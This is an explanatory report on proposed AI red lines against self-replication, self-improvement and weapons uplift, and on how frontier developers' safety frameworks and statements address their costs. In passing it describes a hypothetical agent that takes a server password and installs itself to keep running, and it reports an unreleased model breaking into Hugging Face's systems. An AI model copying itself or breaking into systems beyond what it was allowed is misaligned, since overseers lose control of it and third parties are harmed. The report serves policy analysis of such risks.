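# What the AI industry says loss-of-control and weapons red lines would cost it

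## The proposed red lines and what each would forbid

An AI red line is a limit on what an AI system may do, or on what people may do with it, that its proponents want to keep whatever the benefits of crossing it. Since 2024, scientists have proposed such limits against two dangers in particular: AI systems that copy or improve themselves until nobody can control them, and AI systems that help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Governments have named much the same dangers in more cautious terms. What these limits would cost the AI industry depends heavily on a few qualifying words in the proposals.

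The limits would fall mainly on frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, provides a rough test by defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) applied that test worldwide in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* and placed the frontier developers in the United States and China. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada fell below the threshold, based on estimated computing power.

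### Red lines and thresholds

The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign for an international agreement, describe red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) also distinguishes uses from behaviours. Limits on use apply to the person operating the system, while limits on behaviour apply to the company that designs it, which must ensure that the system stays within them even when a user orders it not to. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post by proponents on the OECD's AI policy website, gives the example of a model that refuses all help with biological weapons, even when users try to get around its safeguards with prompts known as "jailbreaks".

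The red lines on self-improvement, replication and weapons all restrict a system's behaviour, and existing law contains few such restrictions. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union but not the United States or China, and found that prohibitions on what someone does with a system are nearly four times as common as prohibitions on what the system can do. Because hardly anyone has yet had to comply with a behavioural red line, most claims about the cost of such lines are forecasts.

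A threshold, unlike a red line, is a level of capability or risk at which a developer must add safeguards, or stop if it cannot. Developers set their own thresholds in safety frameworks, which are published policies on what they will do when a model reaches each level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the definition Anthropic used, a level of capability that signals "a corresponding need to upgrade the safeguards". One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The scientists' red lines cover similar subjects and would keep any model that crosses one off the market, but a developer may still sell a model that reaches a threshold once the stronger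 safeguards are in place.

In practice, the distinction between red lines and thresholds blurs. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* present the companies' frameworks as red lines already in effect, citing OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" of models above a critical level of cyber-offence capability. But that promise lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet its own standard, so it is a threshold that triggers a pause. Thresholds also tend to be imprecise. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), their definitions are largely qualitative or based on capability alone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that only one of Anthropic's thresholds was at all numerically precise, and that the company did not explain how it would measure it.

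### Copying and self-improvement

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together scientists from China and the West. They met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' account, lists the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the participants. The meeting produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which contains five red lines. The two most relevant here concern weapons and "autonomous replication or improvement". The other three cover power-seeking, deception and autonomous cyberattacks.

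The scientists proposed that no AI system be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". They said this covers both exact copies and the creation of "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". The second category includes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then build their own.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed on 22 September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly. Its signatories, who include employees of several frontier developers, ask governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. The call lists no particular lines. Its organisers, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, give examples in a set of answers published alongside it, but say the campaign endorses none of them. One example would prohibit developing or deploying systems capable of "replicating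 or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organisers credit this to the Chinese and American scientists, although the wording differs from the scientists' own.

The wording about approval is what matters most in both versions. Neither text forbids a company to copy its models or to use AI to build better ones. Autonomous replication here means an AI system copying itself to other computers without human approval. Both texts would forbid it if, for example, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) found the password to a rented server while doing a programming job and installed itself there to keep working after its operator ended the session. A company's engineers could still start a thousand copies of the same model to serve a thousand customers. Commercial AI services depend on running many copies at once.

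The same reading applies to self-improvement. A model may suggest changes to the code that will train its successor, as long as engineers review them and decide to start the training run, but it may not design a successor, train it on the company's computers and deploy it before anyone has decided that it should exist.

The two texts differ on an intermediate case. Suppose a manager approves a project to build the next model, and AI systems then do all the work. The Beijing wording would forbid this because it requires human assistance as well as approval, while the Global Call's wording would allow it because a person authorised it. A developer that wants to automate its research completely could therefore do so with human sign-off under the Global Call's wording, but not under the Beijing wording. The organisers of the Global Call elsewhere summarise the Beijing statement as restricting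 systems that replicate or evolve without human "oversight". This obscures the difference, because oversight is a weaker condition than approval and much weaker than assistance.

Neither text settles who must approve (an engineer, a board or a regulator) or whether one approval can cover an unlimited number of later copies. An ordinary program that starts more copies of a model whenever traffic rises would presumably pass, because someone chose the rule in advance, but by the same reasoning a standing permission to self-improve might pass too. "Improve" is also hard to define. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* describes self-replication as easier to define than power-seeking, since it involves identifiable actions. That seems right for copying but less convincing for improvement, which the paper puts under the same heading. One of the researchers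 interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) pointed out that even a compiler optimisation, a routine step that makes software run faster, might count as self-improvement. The word "significantly" in the Global Call's example would exclude such minor changes, but someone would still have to decide what counts as significant.

### Weapons

Neither proposal's wording on weapons makes an exception for human approval. The Beijing statement would allow no AI system to "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design weapons of mass destruction, or to breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. The Global Call's example would prohibit deploying systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction" or violate the same conventions.

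These lines target weapons uplift, the added ability that a person gains from AI to make or use biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. (Both texts deal with cyberattacks under a separate line.) Uplift is measured against what the person could already do with textbooks, search engines and colleagues, and the Beijing text reflects this with the word "substantially". It would permit a model to explain to a medical student how nerve agents act on the body, because any pharmacology textbook does the same, but not to lead someone without laboratory training through the production and release of a dangerous pathogen. The Global Call uses the verb "facilitate", which specifies no degree, so read literally it would also cover an AI chemistry tutor that saved a weapon-maker one afternoon of work. The organisers probably do not intend this, but a company's lawyer would have to consider it.

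A model for designing vaccines is a harder case. Its purpose is plainly legitimate, but some of what it knows about pathogens could help someone make one more dangerous. The red line applies to the whole system, so the developer could keep the product only if it could keep dangerous answers from the wrong people. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* appears to allow this, since the rule it describes would deny "detailed, actionable assistance" to an unauthorised user. The developer would then keep the product but have to sell it to fewer customers or remove functions, which is still a real cost. The Global Call's version is also milder in that it covers only deployment, so a company could build and study a model with these abilities as long as it did not release it.

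### What governments agreed in Seoul

Two months after the Beijing meeting, 27 countries and the European Union signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The signatories included the United States and the United Kingdom but not China, although the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that Chinese representatives attended and joined the discussions.

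The ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. They recognised that such risks could also come from a model with the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", whether by getting around safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission". Much of this matches the scientists' list, including the words about approval. But the weapons passage is narrower and does not mention nuclear weapons or help given to states. The ministers also wrote "adaptation" where the scientists had written of improvement, and they did not address building more capable successors.

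The governments at Seoul endorsed the scientists' assessment of the risks but did not prohibit anything either. They agreed to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which the risks "would be severe without appropriate mitigations", and aimed to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. This wording allows a model to go ahead if appropriate mitigations are in place. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, used stronger terms in the UK government announcement. She said the sixteen companies that had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments the day before would set levels of risk beyond which they would not release their models.

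### Loss of control, and the burden of proof

The red lines on replication and self-improvement are meant to prevent loss of control. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines this as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible sources of the risk, including self-replication, self-improvement, deception and the autonomous creation of AI models. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) cites this definition alongside the one in the International AI Safety Report, which requires that systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European definition is considerably wider, because it covers a model that obeys shutdown orders only nine times in ten, even if its operators can always regain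 control by cutting its power.

Independent experts wrote the Code, which was published in July 2025. Companies can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among its signatories. These companies have accepted a duty to manage the risk of losing control, which falls well short of accepting a prohibition on the behaviours that might lead to it. The organisers of the Global Call do propose a prohibition that closely fits the definition: no one should develop a system that people cannot immediately terminate if they lose meaningful control of it.

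How a developer must show that it respects such a prohibition may matter more for cost than the prohibition itself. The Beijing scientists put the onus on developers to demonstrate that their systems will not cross the lines, through rigorous testing, "quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a later meeting in Venice, would have frontier developers demonstrate this to their national authorities. On whether developers could do so for many current systems built on large language models, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* answers that "probably they cannot", because nobody can yet trace why such a model produces a given output or rule out every jailbreak. It still argues that AI developers should be held to the same rule as nuclear operators, who must show that a meltdown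 is extremely improbable before they start a reactor, whether or not they know how to build one that safe.

A red line could therefore take a product off the market even though the product never does the forbidden thing, because its developer cannot prove that it never will. Proponents say that no legitimate product needs to cross the lines, which is plausible, since it is hard to think of a customer who wants software that copies itself without permission. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* also maintain that red lines would prevent severe risks "while allowing safe innovation to continue". Proponents would need a separate argument to show that legitimate products could stay on sale under a strict demand for proof.

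Opponents say such red lines would hamper innovation. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* were divided on red lines for autonomous research. One warned that "setting red lines too early could handicap beneficial development". Another, who had worked at a frontier developer, called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which partly supports both sides. The warning about beneficial development is hard to assess because it does not specify which development is at risk or which red lines would stop it.

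The industry's own statements are one way to find out whether the red lines would forbid anything valuable. A frontier developer knows what it sells and plans to sell, and has an obvious motive to tell lawmakers if a proposed rule would forbid a valuable product. A credible example of a legitimate product that had to cross one of these lines would seriously weaken the proponents' case. If companies have spoken only of delay, rivals and innovation in general, the opponents' case has to rest on those concerns.

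## What counts as saying that a product would be lost

Only some of the objections that companies raise to proposed AI rules are about whether a red line would take a legitimate product off the market. For example, the claim that testing would cost millions may be true and important, but a proponent of red lines can accept it and still maintain that nobody needs to sell a system that crosses one.

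### Six kinds of claim

In a hypothetical example, a company sells an AI agent that keeps customers' websites running, and the third section of a bill forbids AI systems from copying themselves to another computer without human approval. The company could object to the bill in six ways.

| Kind of claim | What the speaker claims | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Named loss | The rule would forbid an identified product or use | "Section 3 would outlaw our night repair agent, which copies itself to a spare server when the first one fails." |
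| Delay | The product would arrive later | "New tests would hold the repair agent back for a year." |
| Restricted access | The company could still sell the product, but to fewer customers or with functions removed | "We could sell the agent only to customers with staff on duty all night." |
| Compliance cost | Testing, documents and reports would take money and staff time | "Section 3 would cost us $5 million a year in testing." |
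| Competitive loss | Rivals free of the rule would pull ahead | "Our customers would move to foreign firms that sell the same agent without the limit." |
| General innovation cost | Progress or investment would slow, with no product or use identified | "The bill would chill investment in AI." |

One letter may contain all six, so it is the claim that needs classifying, and not the letter.

A delay differs from a named loss because the product eventually arrives. The difference is clear for a product with a long life, but AI models go out of date so quickly that a company might have no reason to release one that a rule had held back for two years. A company that means this has to explain it, or its statement counts only as a claim of delay.

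Restricted access is harder to separate from a loss, because it depends on whose loss is counted. A small shop with no night staff would lose the repair agent completely, while the company would lose one customer. It seems best to classify the claim by what happens to the product. If people can still buy it with its main function intact, the claim is one of restricted access. If the company had to remove the function people bought it for, it would be selling a different product, and the claim is a named loss.

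Compliance cost counts as a named loss when a company identifies a product it would drop because complying would cost more than the product earns. Competitive loss depends on rivals being free of the rule, so it helps to imagine that every rival has to obey it too. The repair agent would still be unlawful, but the complaint about foreign firms would largely disappear. Campaigners for red lines want an international agreement, and competitive loss as an objection to that is mainly a worry that some countries would stay out or cheat.

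General innovation cost covers what remains. Such a claim may well be correct, but it contains nothing that an outsider could check.

### Four tests

Four questions help to decide whether a company has named a loss, and how much the claim proves.

1. Product: does the statement identify a product or use?
2. Wording: does it identify the words of the rule that would forbid it?
3. Substitute: does it explain why a version that complied would not do?
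4. Size: does it give the loss a size in money, users or time?

A claim that passes on product and wording is a named loss. The other two questions determine how seriously to take it.

Suppose a bill would forbid any AI system to improve itself without human approval, and a company writes to a senator: "The bill's ban on self-improving AI would deny the next generation of coding assistants to the two million programmers who rely on us, and hand the market to China."

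The sentence partly meets the product requirement. "The next generation of coding assistants" is a type of product, but a programmer could not tell from the phrase what would be missing. The assistant need not exist yet, as long as the company describes what it would do.

As worded, the company's sentence does not count as saying that a product would be lost. It mentions the ban but leaves out the condition about human approval. That condition is decisive because the bill would let engineers use AI to write a better assistant and then approve the result. A company's statement could also count if it pointed to a requirement for proof that its product could not meet, but this one does not.

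It also does not explain why an assistant would be useless if engineers approved each update. An explanation would need facts about the product, such as how often the assistant changes and how long an approval takes.

The two million figure counts people who use the current assistant, which the bill would leave on sale, so it doesn't measure the size of the loss. Relevant measures would be how many people would buy the lost version, what they would pay, or how many hours it would save them. The remark about China is a separate claim about competitive loss.

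The same company could have written a much better letter. It could have told the senator that its assistant retrains itself on each customer's code every few minutes, and that section 4 would require an engineer to approve every change. It could have added that 40,000 customers pay $90 million a year for this version, and that customers who tried one with weekly updates cancelled it. A sceptic could still ask whether one standing approval might cover all the updates. But that argument would be about a particular product and a particular phrase, and the senator could settle it by amending the bill.

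### Hard cases

All five of these cases are invented, and each raises a difficulty that real statements are likely to raise too.

Suppose a company uses an AI system only internally, to build its next model. The system has no customers, but building a model is a use, so the company can meet the product requirement. Almost all of the system's value lies in the models it produces. If engineers could build the same model without it in nine more months, the company would lose a tool and its customers would face a delay, and anyone adding up the costs should count the two as one loss. To claim that customers would lose a product, the company would have to explain why engineers could not build the later model without the system, or could not build it at a price anyone would pay. The exact wording of the rule also matters, because a fully automatic system would break any rule that requires human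 assistance as well as approval.

If another company shelves a finished model because of a safety rule but releases a successor four months later that does the same work, customers have only had to wait four months. Whether a product is lost depends on what it does, not what it is called. If the shelved model could work unattended overnight and the successor cannot, customers who wanted that ability have a stronger complaint. The reason for shelving the model also matters, since companies drop products for commercial reasons too. Outsiders may not know that a successor is coming, so what they honestly report as a loss can turn out a few months later to have been a delay.

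A vaccine researcher asks a model how a virus enters human cells, and a filter meant to stop weapon-makers blocks the answer. For the company, which still sells the model, this is restricted access, but the researcher has lost the use entirely unless the company offers a way to verify who she is. Whether the red line caused this loss depends on whether its wording covers her question. The filter may be cruder than the red line requires, in which case a better filter would solve the problem. But if the red line requires proof that no weapon-maker will ever get through, a crude filter may be the only kind that complies, and the company could fairly claim that the red line forbids a legitimate use.

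A rule against AI systems that "facilitate" weapons development would ban a chemistry tutor that might save a weapon-maker an afternoon's work only if the rule were read as broadly as possible. The tutor's developer can name both the product at risk and the wording that threatens it, and has good reason to complain, since a court might read the rule literally. But adding the word "substantially" would be enough to save the tutor, so the complaint is good evidence against that draft but weak evidence against the limit itself.

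The last company would never sell the product it describes, a model that designs nerve agents for anyone who asks, so a rule against it costs the company no sales. The company may have to pay to prove that its other models cannot do the same, which is a compliance cost. It may also argue that the same chemical knowledge supports something it does want to sell, but then it should name that product.

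### Where a company makes the claim

A false claim can pass all four tests. In 1970 Lee Iacocca, the president of Ford, warned that the Clean Air Act "could prevent continued production of automobiles". He named both the product and the law. In its annual report for the same year, Ford told investors it had "no doubt" that the industry would continue to grow. Coleman (2017), in *How Cheap Is Corporate Talk?*, points out that the two statements do not strictly contradict each other. Iacocca may have expected his warnings to soften the Act, and the industry later won delays. Even so, the statements would have given a lawmaker and a shareholder opposite impressions.

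Coleman tested how common such differences are, using a US rule that made oil companies blend renewable fuel into petrol and diesel. He compared each of 56 comments that 36 public companies sent to the Environmental Protection Agency about the 2010 to 2013 standards with the annual report the company filed next. The 16 companies that saw the rule as a risk, most of them in the oil industry, identified more than three times as many harms to themselves in their comments as in their reports. Companies that stood to gain from the rule identified slightly more effects in their reports than in their comments, which suggests that the format of the documents does not explain the gap.

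*Puffery or Promises*, a reply to Coleman, fairly objects that a count of negative statements cannot show that any one of them was false. Coleman's study also covers only one fuel rule, and one person classified all the statements. The study justifies caution about what companies tell regulators, but it does not show how much to discount an AI company's claims.

Companies have reason to be more careful with investors, because investors can sue. The strictest American rule covers the registration statement, which a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. Section 11 of the Securities Act (*Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement* in the U.S. Code) lets buyers sue if the statement contained an untrue material fact, roughly one that a reasonable investor would care about, or left out a material fact that the law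 required or that investors needed in order not to be misled. Buyers don't have to prove culpability (*Supreme Court's Omnicare Decision Muddies Section 11 Opinion Liability Standards*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2015). Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by proving that they investigated properly, but the company cannot.

Companies face less legal risk for opinions than for statements of fact. In the Omnicare case, the Supreme Court held that an opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact just because it later proves wrong (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council*, 2015). A company can still be liable if it did not sincerely hold the opinion, or if it left out facts about the basis for the opinion that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. Gibson Dunn's *Observations and Considerations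 on 2025 Form 10-Ks* accordingly advises companies to present their risk factors, the filing's list of what might go wrong, as beliefs and opinions about the future. A prediction that a red line would end a product will usually take that form, so the threat of a lawsuit gives a company less reason to be accurate about it than about last year's sales.

The same liability also encourages companies to list even remote risks, since omitting a risk can bring a lawsuit and including a remote one seldom does. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, criticised the result in a February 2026 speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*. When the SEC extended risk factors to annual reports in 2005, he and the other commissioners expected two or three pages. Companies instead listed "nearly every conceivable contingency". In 2020 the SEC began to require a summary of any risk section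 longer than fifteen pages, and many companies added the summary without shortening the section. Frontier developers seem to write long risk sections too, judging by CBS News's report *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. According to Holland & Knight's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026), the SEC's reform of risk disclosure was still to come as of late November 2026.

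A statement in a filing that new rules could limit a company's products therefore proves almost nothing. The filing becomes strong evidence when the company names the product, the rule and the revenue at stake, which a generic warning would not need to do. Investors want these details too. In the debate that Bloomberg Government covers in *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate*, Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's oil fund, argued that when many companies share a risk, the most helpful information is how each one is exposed.

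What a filing omits can also be informative. Coleman concludes that a company that warns regulators of a harm but does not warn its investors is either exaggerating to the regulators or failing to disclose a risk. With AI red lines, the company may instead think that the rule will never pass or that the product is too small to matter to shareholders. A company that has never offered shares to the public may have no such filing to compare.

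The legal check is weaker outside the registration statement. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 covers misleading statements to the public more broadly, but an investor who relies on it has to prove culpability. A company commenting to a regulator is responding to a published text, so it can quote the words it objects to, and officials can ask for figures. But the company wants a milder rule and usually knows its own costs better than the regulator does. A company writing a lobbying letter has the same motive and often gives less detail. An executive may speak loosely in an interview, but the journalist can ask which product would be lost, and an evasive answer is worth noting. A social media post deserves the least weight as evidence of a loss because it leaves no room for detail or questions.

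A company's motive can also make a statement more credible. A company that wants a milder rule gains little by telling a legislator that a strict one would cost it almost nothing, so such an admission deserves weight even in a post. It deserves less in a filing, where the company has an interest in reassuring investors.

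## How companies answered the Seoul commitments and the scientists' calls

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China. The commitments are voluntary, but companies that sign them promise to give up any model they cannot make safe enough. A company that expected to lose a product because of this promise could have said so when it signed or when it later wrote the promise into its own policies.

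### What the sixteen companies promised

Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, each company would choose thresholds at which a model's severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It would explain its choice and give examples of intolerable situations in a safety framework due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. If a model reached a threshold, the company would continue only if it judged that safeguards would keep the remaining risk below that threshold. If no safeguards could do so, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

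Suppose a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and the company's filters fail to prevent it. If that ability exceeds the company's threshold, the company has to stop until it has better filters, even if a rival is already selling a similar model. But the company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and judges the filters, so it has several ways to avoid having to stop.

The text also allows the companies' approaches to "evolve in the future", provided they publish the changes and their reasons. This applies to the paragraph containing the promise to stop, so a company can apparently weaken that promise without breaking the commitments. The published reasons are a good place to look for specific losses, because a company that found the promise too expensive would want to describe them.

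### What they said about cost in Seoul

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the press release that announced the commitments, includes statements on behalf of thirteen of the sixteen signatories, all except Mistral, Naver and Samsung. None of the thirteen mentioned losing a product or any other cost. Tom Lue of Google DeepMind expected the commitments to help establish best practices. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, welcomed them as a foundation for "concrete domestic regulation", which suggests that xAI did not fear for its products.

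Two of the statements mentioned openly released models, which a red line might threaten. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, drew attention to Llama 3, a model that Meta let anyone download, and said that "democratizing access" to AI was essential to innovation. Najwa Aaraj of the Technology Innovation Institute repeated the institute's commitment to releasing its language models openly. A developer cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded or stop them from removing its safeguards. A strict limit on help with weapons might therefore rule out the open release of a very capable model, but neither Meta nor the institute made that argument.

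The companies' silence about the cost of the commitments is only weak evidence that it was low. Companies rarely complain in press releases meant to publicise their good conduct. Some signatories also had little new to do, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both adopted safety frameworks in 2023. Anna Makanju of OpenAI described the commitments as a step towards wider use of practices like OpenAI's.

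### The promise in the companies' frameworks

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, which PC Gamer quotes, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. A year after Seoul, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Neither passage made an exception for what rivals might do.

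OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to halting development only at the "Critical" level of capability. OpenAI may release a model at the lower "High" level once it has adequate safeguards. A model reaches the Critical level if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen, or if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of such automation would be a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

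These thresholds largely overlap with the scientists' red lines on weapons and self-improvement. But both companies soon weakened their thresholds on autonomous replication. Anthropic's first policy treated the ability to replicate as a threshold that automatically triggered stronger safeguards. In October 2024, five months after Seoul, the company replaced this with a "checkpoint" that triggers further testing. In April 2025 OpenAI moved replication to a list of subjects for further research, along with nuclear and radiological weapons.

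Neither company cited cost as a reason for these changes. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had concluded that replication, at the level it first considered, did not call for the stronger safeguards. OpenAI considered its own account of how replication might cause severe harm too immature, and added that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. These judgements about risk and evidence may be wrong, but they don't support the idea that a limit on replication would have forced either company to give up a product.

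Not every signatory produced a framework. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, grades nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index found frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none at Mistral or Zhipu (now Z.ai). The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, more than a year after the deadline both companies had accepted. xAI's framework drew criticism that its thresholds are "effectively non-binding" because no procedure connects a breach to a decision about release.

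Mistral answered the institute in a statement to Axios, reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The company publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so customers can adapt the models and add whatever safety controls they need. It also said it was risky for "a handful of companies" to decide in private what is safe for everyone else. This argument is mainly about who should be in control. Mistral could have named a specific loss by arguing that no developer can guarantee the behaviour of a model that customers are free to modify, so requiring such guarantees would end its open models. It would then have had to explain why customers could not use a version that ran on Mistral's own computers.

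### Why Anthropic made its promise conditional

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit" to following on its own. The company now firmly promises to delay a model in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors.

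In the first case, Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it comes to believe that it has lost its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it will delay until it has done at least as well. Neither promise requires Anthropic to wait if a rival is a month behind and has poor safeguards, although a pause would hurt Anthropic most in that kind of race.

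Anthropic has since revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* several times. In the July version, the company says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. It had made a similar point in April, in changes it described as mostly clarifications. The July version also made the threshold for automated research harder to reach. A model does not cross it if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools.

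That threshold defines a "highly capable" model, so the promises that depend on rivals concern a model's ability to speed up AI research. On chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic still plans to keep its existing protections or better ones regardless of what its competitors do, although it doesn't guarantee that they will always be enough. It seems to have decided that it could maintain the weapons safeguards alone but could not pause in the race to automate research unless its rivals did too.

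In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. The second reason was a political climate hostile to regulation. The third was that the safeguards for more advanced models would be very hard for a single company to achieve. Anthropic quoted a report in which the research organisation RAND described its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

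The first two reasons are not about cost, although the political climate does make it less likely that rivals will face the same rules. The third could have supported a specific claim of loss, because if a rule required security that nobody can provide, a company would have to give up every model the rule covered. But Anthropic did not say what such a model would do for its customers, why a less capable one would not serve them, or how much revenue was at stake.

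The policy's main argument is what Anthropic calls a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, those others would set the pace, and responsible developers "would lose their ability to do safety research". Anthropic presents this competitive loss as a loss to the public as well as to itself, which may be right if the company that pauses is more careful than those that overtake it. Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that the situation "has not yet arisen", so the loss was a forecast.

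If Anthropic's competitors can all show that they have contained the risk, however, the company promises to wait until it can do the same. Its stated objection is therefore to being the only company bound, and an international red line that rivals obeyed would largely remove that objection. Anthropic might still not accept the Beijing scientists' wording, because its recommendations for the industry would let a developer fully automate AI research if it could argue convincingly that this was safe. The scientists would require human approval and assistance however convincing the argument.

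Anthropic also said it had introduced its existing safeguards "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". These include filters that block dangerous chemical and biological content, which it activated in May 2025. The company gave no figure, and it had an interest in showing that its old policy had worked. But it was explaining why it could not promise more, so it also had a motive to stress any serious costs, and it stressed such costs only for future safeguards.

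*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely saw its rewrite of the policy as a broken promise. He thought the *Wall Street Journal* had oversimplified but was not wrong in attributing the change to competitive pressure. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research group GovAI, also describes a commitment to pause in the old policy. Anthropic does not really dispute that an unconditional commitment became a conditional one, but it argues that keeping the old promise could have made the world less safe. The episode shows that Anthropic expected that keeping the promise would eventually make it fall behind.

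### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI had added a clause about rivals ten months earlier. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area ("may adjust our requirements," in its summary of the changes). It would first have to confirm rigorously what the rival had done. It would also have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

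Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's 2025 clause as a willingness to consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, and said OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". The change may be smaller than this suggests, because OpenAI's first framework already distinguished the risk before safeguards from the risk after them, so a dangerous capability did not necessarily mean a high final score. The 2025 clause also lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards, which is different from dropping them. Still, the clause made OpenAI's promise depend partly on rivals' models as well as its own.

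OpenAI justifies the clause by saying that its safeguards achieve less once a dangerous model is available elsewhere. If a rival offered detailed help with a known pathogen to anyone who asked, OpenAI's refusal to do the same would protect fewer people. OpenAI does not mention lost customers or products in this argument. But a company would have little reason to relax safeguards that had no drawbacks, so OpenAI presumably expected some, perhaps delays or refusals of legitimate questions. The framework links biological capabilities to "discoveries and cures" and self-improvement to the earlier arrival of helpful capabilities, but it does not identify a cure or a product that its thresholds would prevent.

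In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had found that another, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response, which includes strengthening its safeguards at every stage of training.

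The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally", in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. One reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also retreated from its own. A reviewer also observed that all the developers now held that "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices".

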